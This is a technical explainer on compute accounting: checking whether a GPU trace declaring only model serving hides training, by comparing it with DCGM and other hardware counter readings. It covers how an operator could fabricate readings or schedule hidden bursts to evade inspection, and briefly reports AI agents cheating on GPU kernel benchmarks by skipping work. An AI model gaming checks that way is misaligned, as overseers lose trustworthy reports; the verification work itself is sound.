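# Cross-checking software traces against GPU hardware performance counters

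## GPU kernels, software traces and hardware counters

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing behind modern AI, and two kinds of record can show what a GPU has been doing. A software trace is a time-stamped list of the programs that ran on it. Hardware performance counters are circuits on the chip that count events, such as cycles in which a unit was busy or bytes moved to and from memory. Software on the server writes the trace, and whoever runs the server can rewrite it. But the GPU's work also changes the counters, so comparing the two records may reveal that a trace is false.

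The test matters most when the operator of a data centre declares that a cluster of GPUs spent the month serving a finished model to users, but the inspector checking the operator's claims suspects that the cluster also trained a new model. The operator hands over a trace that records only serving work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that some proposed agreements on AI would restrict training above a set amount of computation but not the running of finished models. A register of chips, or proof of where they are, does not help unless the regulator also understands what they are computing. Even if every line of a trace is true, the operator may have left lines out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a remedy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* called compute accounting, in which the inspector measures how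 much computing the chips did and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

### How work reaches a GPU

A GPU runs work sent by a host, a server with an ordinary processor (CPU) and an operating system. A program that the host starts on the GPU is called a kernel, and starting one is called a launch. A kernel typically does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. According to *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide, a launch often starts millions of threads, all running the kernel's code in parallel. The GPU distributes the threads across its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processing blocks that do the calculating. The A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 108 SMs.

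The host adds kernel launches to a queue and continues without waiting for each kernel to finish, while the GPU works through the queue in order, as NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains. A program can use several queues at once, and kernels from different queues may overlap. Because a kernel runs later than the host requests it, only the time when it runs is useful for comparison with the counters.

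### Training and inference

A GPU runs a language model mostly as a long series of matrix multiplications. The largest matrices hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) divide a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a change in each weight would change the error. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer step updates the weights, which involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing in memory.

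Inference, or running a trained model, needs only forward passes. In prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, many tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each. Prefill looks much like the forward pass of training, since both multiply large matrices together. Decode multiplies the same large weight matrices by only a few rows of numbers and spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Since both training and inference use forward passes, an inspector checking for training looks for backward passes and optimizer steps.

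### What a trace contains

Traces usually come from profilers, tools that programmers use to find out why their code is slow. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, includes one. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* (2026) describes each kernel in a PyTorch trace as a single event with a start time, a duration and a queue, but no information about what happened inside the kernel. The trace records matrix shapes with the host operation that led to the launch, and only if the user has switched on shape recording. Links in the file connect that operation to the kernel.

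The excerpt below is invented. It joins each kernel to its shapes, simplifies the names, and leaves out the kernels that would run in between. Times are in microseconds.

| Kernel | Matrix shapes | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| matmul_fp16 | 4096 × 4096 by 4096 × 4096 | 0 | 550 |
| activation_fp16 | 4096 × 4096 | 556 | 57 |
| matmul_fp16 | 16 × 4096 by 4096 × 4096 | 840 | 28 |
| activation_fp16 | 16 × 4096 | 871 | 3 |

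The first multiplication is prefill, in which 4,096 prompt tokens pass through one weight matrix. The third row is decode, with one new token for each of 16 users. No row is labelled "inference", so a reader has to work that out from the shapes and their order. An unaltered trace of training would be easier to recognise, because PyTorch runs the backward pass on a separate host thread and gives its operations identifiable names. An operator who wanted to hide training would remove or rename those entries. The file is plain JSON, which any script can read or write.

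### What a counter records

Hardware counters, by contrast, come from a performance monitor built into the GPU, and NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes the overhead of reading it as very low. The guide distinguishes these counts from metrics that a profiler collects by patching extra instructions into a kernel, which slows the kernel down. Because a chip contains many copies of each unit, the tools combine the counts, for instance as a sum or an average over all the SMs.

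*EROICA* (2025), a paper on troubleshooting large training runs, lists NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) for monitoring whole clusters, Nsight Systems and the PyTorch profiler for timelines, and Nsight Compute for detailed measurements of individual kernels. DCGM is the natural choice for an inspector who has to account for a month of activity. It takes one reading a second by default and at most ten, and NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation for DCGM describes the results as "interval averages, not a kernel trace".

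That averaging discards the kernels' order, names and shapes. One second has room for more than 30,000 kernels as short as the decode multiplication above, and DCGM reduces them all to one figure for tensor-core activity (the share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units are busy), one for memory activity, and a handful of others. NVIDIA gives the example of a tensor-core reading of 20%, which could mean that a fifth of the SMs ran at full capacity for the whole interval, that all of them ran at a fifth of their capacity, or that all of them ran at full capacity for a fifth of the time. Mixtures of these would also give 20%.

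Nsight Compute can recover much of the detail, but it slows the work too much for continuous use. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, which means that the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. DCGM's profiling readings and NVIDIA's developer profilers also compete for the same counter hardware, so NVIDIA advises users to pause DCGM while a profiler runs. While paused, DCGM returns blank readings. If an operator makes the trace with Nsight Systems, a gap in the readings for the period that the trace covers may therefore have an innocent explanation.

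### The cross-check in three steps

The inspector begins with the claimed trace and cuts it into the same intervals as the counter readings, say one second each.

The second step is to calculate the readings that the trace implies. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* arithmetic operations, so the prefill multiplication in the excerpt takes 137 billion. An A100's published peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion operations a second, the figure used in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). At that rate, the tensor cores are busy for about 440 of the kernel's 550 microseconds. If the trace lists 900 such kernels in one second, and nothing else that uses the tensor cores, it implies tensor-core activity of about 40%.

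Decode's multiplication needs only about half a billion operations, which take less than 2 microseconds of tensor-core time. But the GPU must fetch some 34 megabytes of weights, which takes about 22 microseconds at the A100's full memory speed of 1,555 gigabytes a second. If these kernels fill a whole second, the counters should show very busy memory and tensor cores in use about 6% of the time.

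In the third step, the inspector compares the calculated readings with the recorded ones. If the trace implies 40% and the counter shows 70%, either the GPU did matrix work that is missing from the trace or the calculation is off. An example from NVIDIA shows how the calculation can be off. A test program that loads an A100's tensor cores as heavily as it can reaches about 253 trillion operations a second, which is 81% of the published peak, but DCGM reports tensor-core activity of about 93%. The gap probably arises because the published peak assumes a faster clock than the chip was running at, whereas the counter measures activity as a share of the cycles that elapsed. An inspector who relied on the published peak would get a result 12 percentage points too low, even if the trace were complete.

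Two recent projects resemble this procedure, but neither starts from a full trace. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) addresses almost the same dispute, in which the operator declares prefill, decode and idle time and the verifier looks for hidden training. It uses a probe outside the chip to measure the electric current flowing into the GPU, then compares the measurements with earlier recordings of the declared work. Wave, by Xu and colleagues, does use GPU counters, but to check the size of a model. The published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) tests, among other things, whether a model smaller than the promised minimum could have produced the readings. This might be useful to a cloud customer who paid for a large model and suspects they are getting a small one.

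### Whether the readings constrain the trace, and whether they are true

Even if the readings are genuine, the inspector can infer with certainty only from a trace to the readings it implies, not from the readings back to a trace. Kimpson and colleagues show that the reverse problem has no unique answer for electrical power, because a little computation at high energy per operation can draw the same power as a lot of computation at low energy per operation. Many workloads therefore fit the same power reading. Counters supply several numbers where a power meter supplies one, which should rule out some of these workloads but does not narrow them to one.

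The 900 multiplications in the one-second interval could come from serving long prompts or from training. Training would do 300 of them in forward passes and 600 in backward passes, because each forward multiplication has two backward counterparts that each take the same amount of arithmetic. Tensor-core activity is 40% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The optimizer step's memory traffic might still reveal the training, but an operator can run that step less often or mix in real serving to dilute its signal. How much room this leaves for a false trace depends on arithmetic and chip behaviour, and experiments can help to measure it.

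Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a model's chip activity to look much the same whether it is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. This ambiguity does not hinder an inspector who only wants to rule out training, and it preserves some privacy for users. Scher and Thiergart are less sure how finely an inspector would have to define each permitted workload.

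Whether the readings are genuine depends on who handles them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control reads the counters. The operator could therefore report invented figures, or replay readings from permitted work while running something else. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, add that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise the device itself. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results on data-centre operators hold only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering the counter values or feeding in synthetic ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that hardware backing could increase confidence that reports came from the chip under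 inspection.

An operator who can falsify the counter readings can defeat the comparison, however hard it would be to find a false trace that fits the true readings. The operator can invent a trace, apply the inspector's own second step to it, add plausible noise, and hand over the trace and the resulting readings, which will agree. Adding more counters to the comparison only gives the operator more values to fabricate. An external probe like Kimpson's avoids most of this problem because it belongs to the inspector, but it delivers a single signal, with no separate figures for tensor cores, memory and links.

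## What each counter measures

The names of GPU readings are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, can report "GPU utilization" of 100% for a chip whose tensor cores are almost idle, and the figure is correct under the tool's definition. Before comparing a reading with a trace, an inspector has to know what the chip counted and what the software divided that count by.

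Two NVIDIA interfaces supply the readings. DCGM gives each reading a field number. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the library behind nvidia-smi, offers a similar set under the name GPM (GPU performance monitoring). According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, GPM works only on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and later ones. An inspector of A100s therefore has to use DCGM.

### Definitions

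Some of the definitions depend on the warp, a group of 32 threads that an SM runs together. Each SM of an A100 can hold 2,048 threads, or 64 warps. The table draws on NVIDIA's DCGM documentation and its *Field Identifiers*. *Field Identifiers* uses different names for some fields but the same numbers.

| Reading (DCGM field) | What the chip counts | Divided by | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics-engine activity (1001) | Time with any graphics or compute engine busy | Elapsed time | Share |
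| SM activity (1002) | Cycles with at least one warp on the SM, averaged over all SMs | Elapsed cycles | Share |
| SM occupancy (1003) | Warps on the SM, averaged over cycles and SMs | Most warps the SM can hold | Share |
| Tensor activity (1004) | Cycles with any tensor pipeline active | Elapsed cycles, at the peak sustained rate | Share |
| Memory activity (1005) | Cycles with data moving to or from main memory | Elapsed cycles | Share |
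| PCIe sent, received (1009, 1010) | Bytes, including protocol headers | Length of the interval | Bytes per second |
| NVLink sent, received (1011, 1012) | Bytes | Length of the interval | Bytes per second |

Graphics-engine activity covers computing as well as graphics, and rises whenever a program has work in progress anywhere on the chip. SM activity also depends on how much of the chip the work occupies. For example, a kernel that keeps 54 of an A100's 108 SMs busy for a whole second gives a reading of 50%. A warp counts as active even while it waits for data from memory. NVIDIA therefore considers SM activity of 80% or more necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the GPU.

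Occupancy measures how many warps the SMs hold as a share of the most they can hold. If every SM holds 8 warps out of a possible 64, SM activity is 100% and occupancy is 12.5%. Work can be fast even at low occupancy. Large matrix multiplications often have low occupancy because each thread needs so many registers (small stores for its working values) that few warps fit on an SM. NVIDIA treats higher occupancy as a sign of more effective use only where memory bandwidth limits the kernel.

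Together, these figures remove some of the ambiguity in a tensor reading of 20%. If graphics-engine activity is 100% and SM activity is 20%, about a fifth of the SMs probably did all the work. If both are 20%, the whole chip probably worked for a fifth of the time. If both are close to 100%, the SMs held warps throughout but used their tensor cores lightly. Mixtures of these cases can still give the same three numbers.

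Tensor activity counts cycles, and the amount of arithmetic in a cycle depends on the number format. DCGM has separate fields for integer (IMMA), half-precision (HMMA) and double-precision (DFMA) tensor work. Neither DCGM nor GPM lists a field for the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that newer GPUs support. An H100's peak rate is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the same tensor activity can represent different amounts of computation. Nsight Compute instead divides tensor work between a "tensor" pipeline and a "TC" pipeline with separate counters, according to descriptions quoted in a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, so someone who reads only one counter could miss the work recorded by the other.

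Memory activity covers only the GPU's main memory. All traffic to main memory goes through a cache on the chip, and data that a kernel finds in the cache isn't counted. In NVIDIA's tensor-core test on an A100, for example, DCGM reports memory activity of 0.000, presumably because the test keeps reusing a small amount of data. NVIDIA puts the highest memory activity achievable in practice at about 80%, so a reading of 77% means that the memory is nearly saturated. GPM defines its memory figure differently, as the percentage of the theoretical maximum bandwidth used, so an inspector shouldn't assume that the two interfaces would give the same number for the same traffic.

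PCIe connects the GPU to the host, while NVLink connects it to other GPUs. "Sent" and "received" are relative to the GPU, so a copy from the GPU to the host counts as sent. NVIDIA's profiling documentation says the NVLink byte count excludes protocol headers, but *Field Identifiers* says it includes them. Measuring a transfer of known size would show which is correct for a particular GPU and software version.

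DCGM also has fields for the ordinary arithmetic units, which handle much of the work outside matrix multiplication, including the optimizer step. Despite their names, the FP32 field includes integer arithmetic, and the FP16 field leaves out 16-bit work on the tensor cores.

GPM adds counters for context switches, in which the GPU saves one program's state to run another. If an operator declares that each GPU runs a single serving program, a high count might suggest that another program was sharing the chip. NVIDIA also lets operators partition some GPUs into as many as seven instances, and DCGM can report on the whole device or on one instance. An inspector would want whole-device readings, since readings from the declared instance alone would omit whatever ran in the others.

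### Why "GPU utilization" says little about computation

The GPU utilization figure most people see comes from nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time during which one or more kernels were running, over a sample period of 1/6 second to 1 second. A kernel that uses a single SM therefore counts as much as one that uses all of them. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* returns the same figure.

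No counter measures model FLOPs utilisation, which AI developers often quote for training runs. Developers work out how much arithmetic the model needs for the tokens it processed, divide by the time taken, and express the result as a share of the chip's published peak.

The following table gives calculated values for three kernels on an A100. Two are the prefill and decode multiplications from the trace excerpt above, and the third is a loop in which a single warp on one SM repeats a trivial calculation. Each kernel runs back to back for one second. The multiplications use new matrices each time, and each SM that takes part in them holds 8 warps.

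| Measure | Prefill multiplication | Decode multiplication | Loop on one SM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPU utilization (nvidia-smi) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SM activity | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| SM occupancy | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| Tensor activity | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Model FLOPs utilisation | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Memory activity | 12% | 77% | 0% |

GPU utilization, as reported by nvidia-smi, is the same for the loop, prefill and decode. SM activity distinguishes the loop from the other two, but only tensor and memory activity distinguish prefill from decode. An operator who recorded only GPU utilization can show that the chips were running something, but very little else.

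Tensor activity and model FLOPs utilisation agree in the table because the calculation assumes that the chip runs at the clock speed used for its published peak and that the model needs every multiplication the chip performs. Either assumption can be false. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. If the forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic and the backward pass two, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. The tensor counter registers all four, while model FLOPs utilisation includes only the three that the model needs. At the published clock speed, tensor activity of 40% would then correspond to model FLOPs utilisation of 30%. An inspector who measured the 40% and mistook the developer's 30% for tensor activity would wrongly conclude that a quarter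 of the work was undeclared.

Some evidence from a working cluster supports preferring SM activity to the nvidia-smi figure. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) compared four weeks of readings from 208 H100s with the GPUs' power draw. The correlation with power was 0.79 for nvidia-smi's GPU utilization, 0.84 for occupancy, 0.86 for GPM's own version of GPU utilization, and 0.95 for SM activity. Power is an imperfect proxy for computation, but a good measure of activity should follow it fairly closely.

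SM activity can exceed GPU utilization, even though an SM can be active only while a kernel is running, because GPU utilization is a share of time, SM activity is a share of clock cycles, and an idle GPU slows its clock. For example, if a GPU runs kernels for 30 seconds at 2,000 MHz and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 MHz, the busy half contributes 60 billion cycles and the idle half only about 10 billion. If every SM is active throughout the busy half, SM activity for the minute is about 85%, while GPU utilization is 50%.

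Tensor activity appears to behave in the same way. The effect can produce large discrepancies with Nsight Compute, and Wassermann and colleagues correct for it using clock speeds sampled over the same period. The correction can be made later only if the clock speed, which DCGM reports as field 100, was recorded during the measurement.

### Reads, writes and the cost of separating them

No DCGM field separates memory reads from writes. Field 1005 counts cycles in which data moves in either direction, and the GPM list in NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* also has one bandwidth figure for both. This is easy to overlook because PCIe and NVLink have separate readings for each direction.

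The read-write ratio would help an inspector looking for training. The decode multiplication reads about 33.7 megabytes, almost all of it weights, and writes 0.13 megabytes of results, a ratio of roughly 257 to 1. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. At each step it reads the weight, its gradient (the calculated effect of a change in that weight on the error) and the two averages, then writes back the weight and the averages. If all these numbers have the same format, the ratio is 4 to 3. Either workload can keep the memory close to saturation, and field 1005 would then look much the same for both.

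To obtain the ratio, an inspector needs a developer profiler or the interface beneath it. A reply in *Measuring peak read/write bandwidth across device memory*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the relevant Nsight Compute metrics as `dram__bytes_read.sum` and `dram__bytes_write.sum`. Programmers can also build their own tools on CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling library. The recommended use of its profiling interface is to collect data kernel by kernel, according to another forum exchange, *Which foundational libraries do the high-frequency GPU metrics in Nsight Systems come from?*

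Much of Nsight Compute's slowdown comes from replay, NVIDIA's term for running the same kernel several times. The tool may have to do this because the GPU can collect only a limited number of counters at once. It saves the memory that the kernel can access, runs the kernel with one group of counters, restores whatever the kernel overwrote, and runs it again with the next group. If one pass is enough, the tool skips the saving and restoring. The two byte counters might fit into one pass, and the slowdown should then be well below the 13- to 54-fold range that Rahman and Tajdari cite for the tool.

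Nsight Compute is hard to use on live work for other reasons too. A kernel that depends on responses from the host while it runs will typically hang under replay. Nsight Compute can instead rerun the whole program for each group of counters, but the program must then launch the same kernels every time, which a server answering users' requests won't normally do. The tool also resets a cache between replay passes, so a kernel may fetch data from main memory that it would usually have found on the chip, which inflates the count of bytes read. Nsight Compute is therefore better suited to a short repeat of a declared job than to a month of service.

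Continuous monitoring and detailed profiling require the same access rights. Since version 418.43 of NVIDIA's Linux driver, reading the GPU's counters has required administrator privileges, and NVIDIA tells users to start DCGM's background program as a superuser. In a data centre, the operator usually holds those rights, so the inspector depends on the operator for access to the counters or for the readings.

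### What an average hides

GPM is no faster than DCGM, because its two samples have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart. Wassermann and colleagues explain that with GPM, the counters accumulate continuously and the software calculates each reading from the values at the start and end of the interval. A GPM reading therefore includes the cycles from a brief burst of work between samples, but doesn't show when the burst happened.

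The A100 test shows the effect on a small scale. Tensor activity stays at about 93% once the test is under way, but the first non-zero reading is 52.7% because the work began partway through that second. The tensor reading alone could equally come from a GPU that ran at 53% for the whole second. Graphics-engine activity again helps distinguish the two cases. It was 55.2% in that second and about 97% afterwards, which suggests that the GPU was idle for a little over 40% of the second.

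Serving a language model raises the same problem at a much finer scale. If a decode step takes 5 milliseconds, one second holds 200 of them, and even the shortest interval holds 20. Suppose tensor activity averages 5% during decode and 80% during the large multiplications in prefill and training. Three one-second intervals with very different activity can then produce the same reading.

| What the GPU does in one second | One-second reading | Ten readings of 100 milliseconds |
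|---|---:|---|
| 4.75 ms of decode, then 0.25 ms of prefill, repeated 200 times | 8.75% | Ten of 8.75% |
| 950 ms of decode and a single 50 ms burst of prefill | 8.75% | Nine of 5%, one of 42.5% |
| 950 ms of decode and a single 50 ms burst of training | 8.75% | Nine of 5%, one of 42.5% |

The shorter interval shows that a burst took place if the burst falls inside a single interval, but it can't show whether the burst was prefill or training. Fifty milliseconds in every second adds up to 36 hours on each GPU over 30 days.

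The inspector would need readings less than 5 milliseconds apart to see an individual decode step, and far more frequent ones to see individual kernels like the 28-microsecond decode multiplication. Nsight Systems comes closer to this than DCGM does. According to NVIDIA, it can plot PCIe, NVLink, memory, SM and tensor activity along a timeline, and a reply in the forum thread *How to get memory access profile (over time) inside a kernel?* describes the sampling as high-frequency. The values are still totals for the whole GPU, so the tool can't divide activity between overlapping kernels.

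An operator's existing records may be much coarser. Omnia, software for setting up and monitoring computing clusters, collects readings from NVIDIA and AMD GPUs every ten seconds by default, according to its *DCGM Metrics*. At that interval, one reading covers 2,000 decode steps. Omnia's list of utilisation metrics also includes the nvidia-smi figure, which would be 100% in all three seconds in the table.

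An inspector who wants to account for all the computing in a month may find a running total more useful than a finer average. In January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues regretted that users of GPM couldn't retrieve the raw counts. But NVIDIA's current list includes totals since the last reboot for SM cycles, tensor cycles, and PCIe and NVLink traffic. Subtracting one reading from another taken a month later would give the month's tensor cycles, even if readings in between were missing. A reboot would restart the count, so the inspector would also need a reading just before each reboot. The list has no total for main memory, so measuring memory activity still requires regular readings.

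On Hopper and later GPUs, an operator could probably use GPM to keep collecting counter readings while recording a trace with Nsight Systems, since Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and either Nsight tool.

### Counters that take turns

Some GPUs can't collect every DCGM reading at once, which adds another source of uncertainty. When a user requests readings that compete for the same circuits, DCGM multiplexes them by switching between groups of counters and estimating each reading from the part of the interval in which its group was connected. Which readings conflict depends on the GPU model. For example, NVIDIA's V100 can't collect SM activity and occupancy alongside tensor activity, but the T4 can.

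The true figure for the second with a 50-millisecond burst is 8.75%, but DCGM could misreport it if the tensor counter is connected for only half of that second, in turns longer than the burst. If the burst falls while the counter is disconnected, DCGM measures only decode and reports 5%. If the whole burst falls within one of the counter's turns, it makes up a tenth of the observed time and DCGM reports 12.5%. These errors should average out over many seconds, unless the operator can predict the turns and schedule work around them.

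Multiplexing can also produce false zeros. NVIDIA warns that at higher sampling rates DCGM returns zeros while it is still assembling a group of readings. A zero may therefore mean either that the GPU was idle or that DCGM had no measurement yet.

An inspector can often avoid multiplexing by choosing the fields carefully. DCGM has a command that lists which fields a GPU can collect together. On the T4, SM activity, occupancy and tensor activity are in the same compatible group, while memory, PCIe, NVLink and graphics-engine activity use separate circuits. DCGM can therefore collect everything in the table of definitions without multiplexing, but adding activity for the ordinary FP16 or FP64 units would require it. NVIDIA advises users to check the list on each GPU rather than assume that different generations support the same fields.

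### Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's monitoring libraries provide some close equivalents. AMD's *Data Fields* for the ROCm SMI library lists the average activity of the graphics engine and of the memory controller. It also lists the occupancy of compute units, AMD's counterpart to SMs, with the information about each process. This could help an inspector see how programs shared a GPU, which NVIDIA's device-level occupancy doesn't show. The separate AMD SMI library has fields for memory-controller activity and for traffic over the links.

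Google's cloud monitoring reports TensorCore utilisation and memory-bandwidth utilisation for its TPUs. Unlike an NVIDIA Tensor Core, a TPU TensorCore is a whole processor core, with vector and scalar units as well as matrix units. Amazon's neuron-monitor tool reports utilisation for each NeuronCore in a Trainium chip, and a NeuronCore is also a complete processor with several kinds of unit. An inspector therefore can't compare TensorCore or NeuronCore utilisation directly with NVIDIA's tensor activity.

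## Calculating the counter readings a trace implies

If a trace gives the matrix shapes, number format and duration of every kernel, an inspector can work out by hand roughly what the tensor, memory and NVLink counters should show. The same arithmetic gives the shortest time a GPU could have taken to run each kernel, so it can expose some false traces before anyone looks at a counter. The examples below use the SXM version of the H100, which has 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second and a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

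### The shortest possible duration

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* shows that multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes 2*MNK* operations, because each of the *MN* numbers in the result takes *K* multiplications and *K* additions. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so if the GPU reads each input from main memory once and writes the result back once, it reads 2(*MK* + *KN*) bytes and writes 2*MN* bytes.

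A multiplication in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, has *M* = 8,192, *K* = 8,192 and *N* = 28,672 when the model processes 8,192 tokens at once. It needs 3.85 trillion operations, which take 3.89 milliseconds at peak speed. It also moves 1.07 gigabytes, which takes 0.32 milliseconds. A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the shortest possible duration is the longer of the two, 3.89 milliseconds. This method is the roofline model, which *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) traces to Williams and colleagues in 2009.

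A trace that gives this kernel a duration of 2 milliseconds is false, because the GPU would have needed to do 1,924 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost twice its peak.

An inspector could easily miss this by using the wrong peak rate. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model explains in *All About Rooflines* that the chip reaches this rate only with structured sparsity, which relies on a fixed pattern of zeros in one of the matrices. The peak rate for ordinary multiplications is half that. With the datasheet figure, the inspector would calculate a shortest duration of 1.94 milliseconds, and the false entry would pass. The H100's ordinary 8-bit peak is also about 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the inspector needs to know the number format as well as the matrix shapes.

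With 64 tokens in place of 8,192, as in decode for 64 users, memory sets the limit.

| | 8,192 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operations | 3.85 trillion | 30.1 billion |
| Time at peak arithmetic speed | 3.89 ms | 0.030 ms |
| Bytes moved | 1.07 GB | 474 MB |
| Time at full memory speed | 0.32 ms | 0.142 ms |
| Shortest duration | 3.89 ms | 0.142 ms |
| Operations per byte | 3,584 | 63 |
| Tensor activity at that duration | 100% | 21% |
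| Memory activity at that duration | 8% | 100% |

The smaller multiplication does 1/128 as much arithmetic, but the GPU still has to fetch all 470 megabytes of weights. On an H100, memory bandwidth is the limit below about 295 operations per byte (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second), and arithmetic is the limit above that. When the number of tokens is small compared with *K* and *N*, a 16-bit multiplication does roughly one operation per byte for each token, so it needs about 300 tokens at once to keep the tensor cores fully busy.

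Hari and colleagues use the same kind of limit to catch AI agents that cheat when writing GPU kernels. If a kernel finishes faster than the limit allows, it must have skipped some work. They combine this test with an AI reviewer, and without such checks their reported speed-ups would have been inflated by up to 1.9 times. An operator who fills a trace with serving work that never happened risks failing the same test.

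But the limit rules out only durations that are too short. If an operator claims that the 64-token multiplication took a millisecond, the claim is consistent with the roofline model, even though the GPU could have spent most of that time on something else. To challenge the entry, the inspector needs either the counters or a good estimate of how long the kernel takes.

### From operations to tensor activity

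The tensor counter measures cycles, so the inspector should convert operations into cycles. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, reports that each of the H100's 132 SMs does 4,096 16-bit tensor operations per cycle, and that the tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz in this format. Multiplying these three figures gives the published 989 trillion operations a second.

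The 8,192-token multiplication therefore occupies the tensor cores for 7.12 million cycles at any clock speed. DCGM divides this by the total number of elapsed cycles, which does depend on clock speed. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large multiplication continuously on an H100, power and heat limits made the clock vary between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz, with an average of 1,352 MHz. At that average, the 8,192-token multiplication takes at least 5.3 milliseconds. If the trace gives 5.5 milliseconds, about 7.44 million cycles elapse, so tensor activity should be 96%. An inspector who assumed 1,830 MHz would expect 71% and might wrongly attribute the difference to hidden work.

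DCGM reports clock speed as a reading at one instant, unlike tensor activity. Over long periods, this makes little difference. Pedersen and colleagues subsampled 50 minutes of readings from a GB200, a newer NVIDIA product, at intervals of up to 30 seconds, and their estimate of arithmetic throughput stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the one based on every reading. The running total of tensor cycles described above would avoid the problem, since the inspector could add up the cycles implied by every kernel in the trace and compare the two totals. The inspector would first have to check whether NVIDIA's total sums the cycles across SMs or averages them.

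### Decode with a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a server with eight H100s runs a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights for 64 users at once. Suppose also that each GPU holds an equal share of every weight matrix (tensor parallelism) and that the GPUs read all the weights once per decode step.

Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts the weights at 140 gigabytes, so each of the eight GPUs holds 17.5 gigabytes and needs at least 5.2 milliseconds to read its share. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 1.12 trillion operations per GPU for 64 tokens, which take 1.13 milliseconds at peak speed. Tensor activity should therefore be at most about 22% at the published clock speed, and a reading of 60% would be inconsistent with an operator's declaration of only this kind of decode.

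Besides the weights, the GPU reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. The language model needs these to produce the next token. *Inference Arithmetic* (Finn) adds the cache for all users to the weights before dividing by memory speed. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (Denneman, 2026) gives the cache size for Llama 3.1 70B as 327,680 bytes per token. If each of the 64 users has a conversation of 4,096 tokens, every GPU must read another 10.7 gigabytes per step. The shortest step then takes 8.4 milliseconds, and tensor activity drops to about 14%, even with the extra arithmetic for the longer conversations. The inspector therefore needs the lengths of the conversations as well as the number of users.

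Communication slows the step further. Each GPU calculates only part of each layer's result, so the GPUs add their parts together twice per layer in an operation called an all-reduce. Chiu (2026), in *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, measured a minimum of about 23 microseconds per all-reduce on four H100s, however small the message. Having the GPU replay a recorded sequence of kernels, instead of launching each one from the host, reduced this to 13.7 microseconds. A decode step through 80 layers needs 160 all-reduces, which add 2.2 to 3.7 milliseconds if no other work overlaps with them.

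Adding this communication time to the 5.2 milliseconds for reading the weights makes communication about 30–41% of the step. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar range, 30–40%, from profiling decode. Tensor activity would be 13–15% and memory activity 59–70%, well below the 22% and 100% that the roofline model allows.

A decode step writes very little. *What is your GPU*, from imec, explains that the model reads the whole cache but appends only one token to it for each user. In this example, those writes total 2.6 megabytes per GPU. If every matrix multiplication also wrote its result to main memory, the total would rise to about 260 megabytes, or one byte written for about every 70 read. Other kernels between the multiplications could lower the ratio of reads to writes further, but not close to 1.

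### The optimizer step

Training usually uses mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the forward and backward passes and a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer. For each weight, Adam reads 14 bytes: a 2-byte gradient, the 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages. It then writes the updated 4-byte copy, both averages and a new 2-byte weight, also 14 bytes. The ratio of reads to writes is 1 to 1, compared with the 4 to 3 calculated earlier for a single number format. If the training program keeps its gradients in 32 bits, the ratio is 16 to 14.

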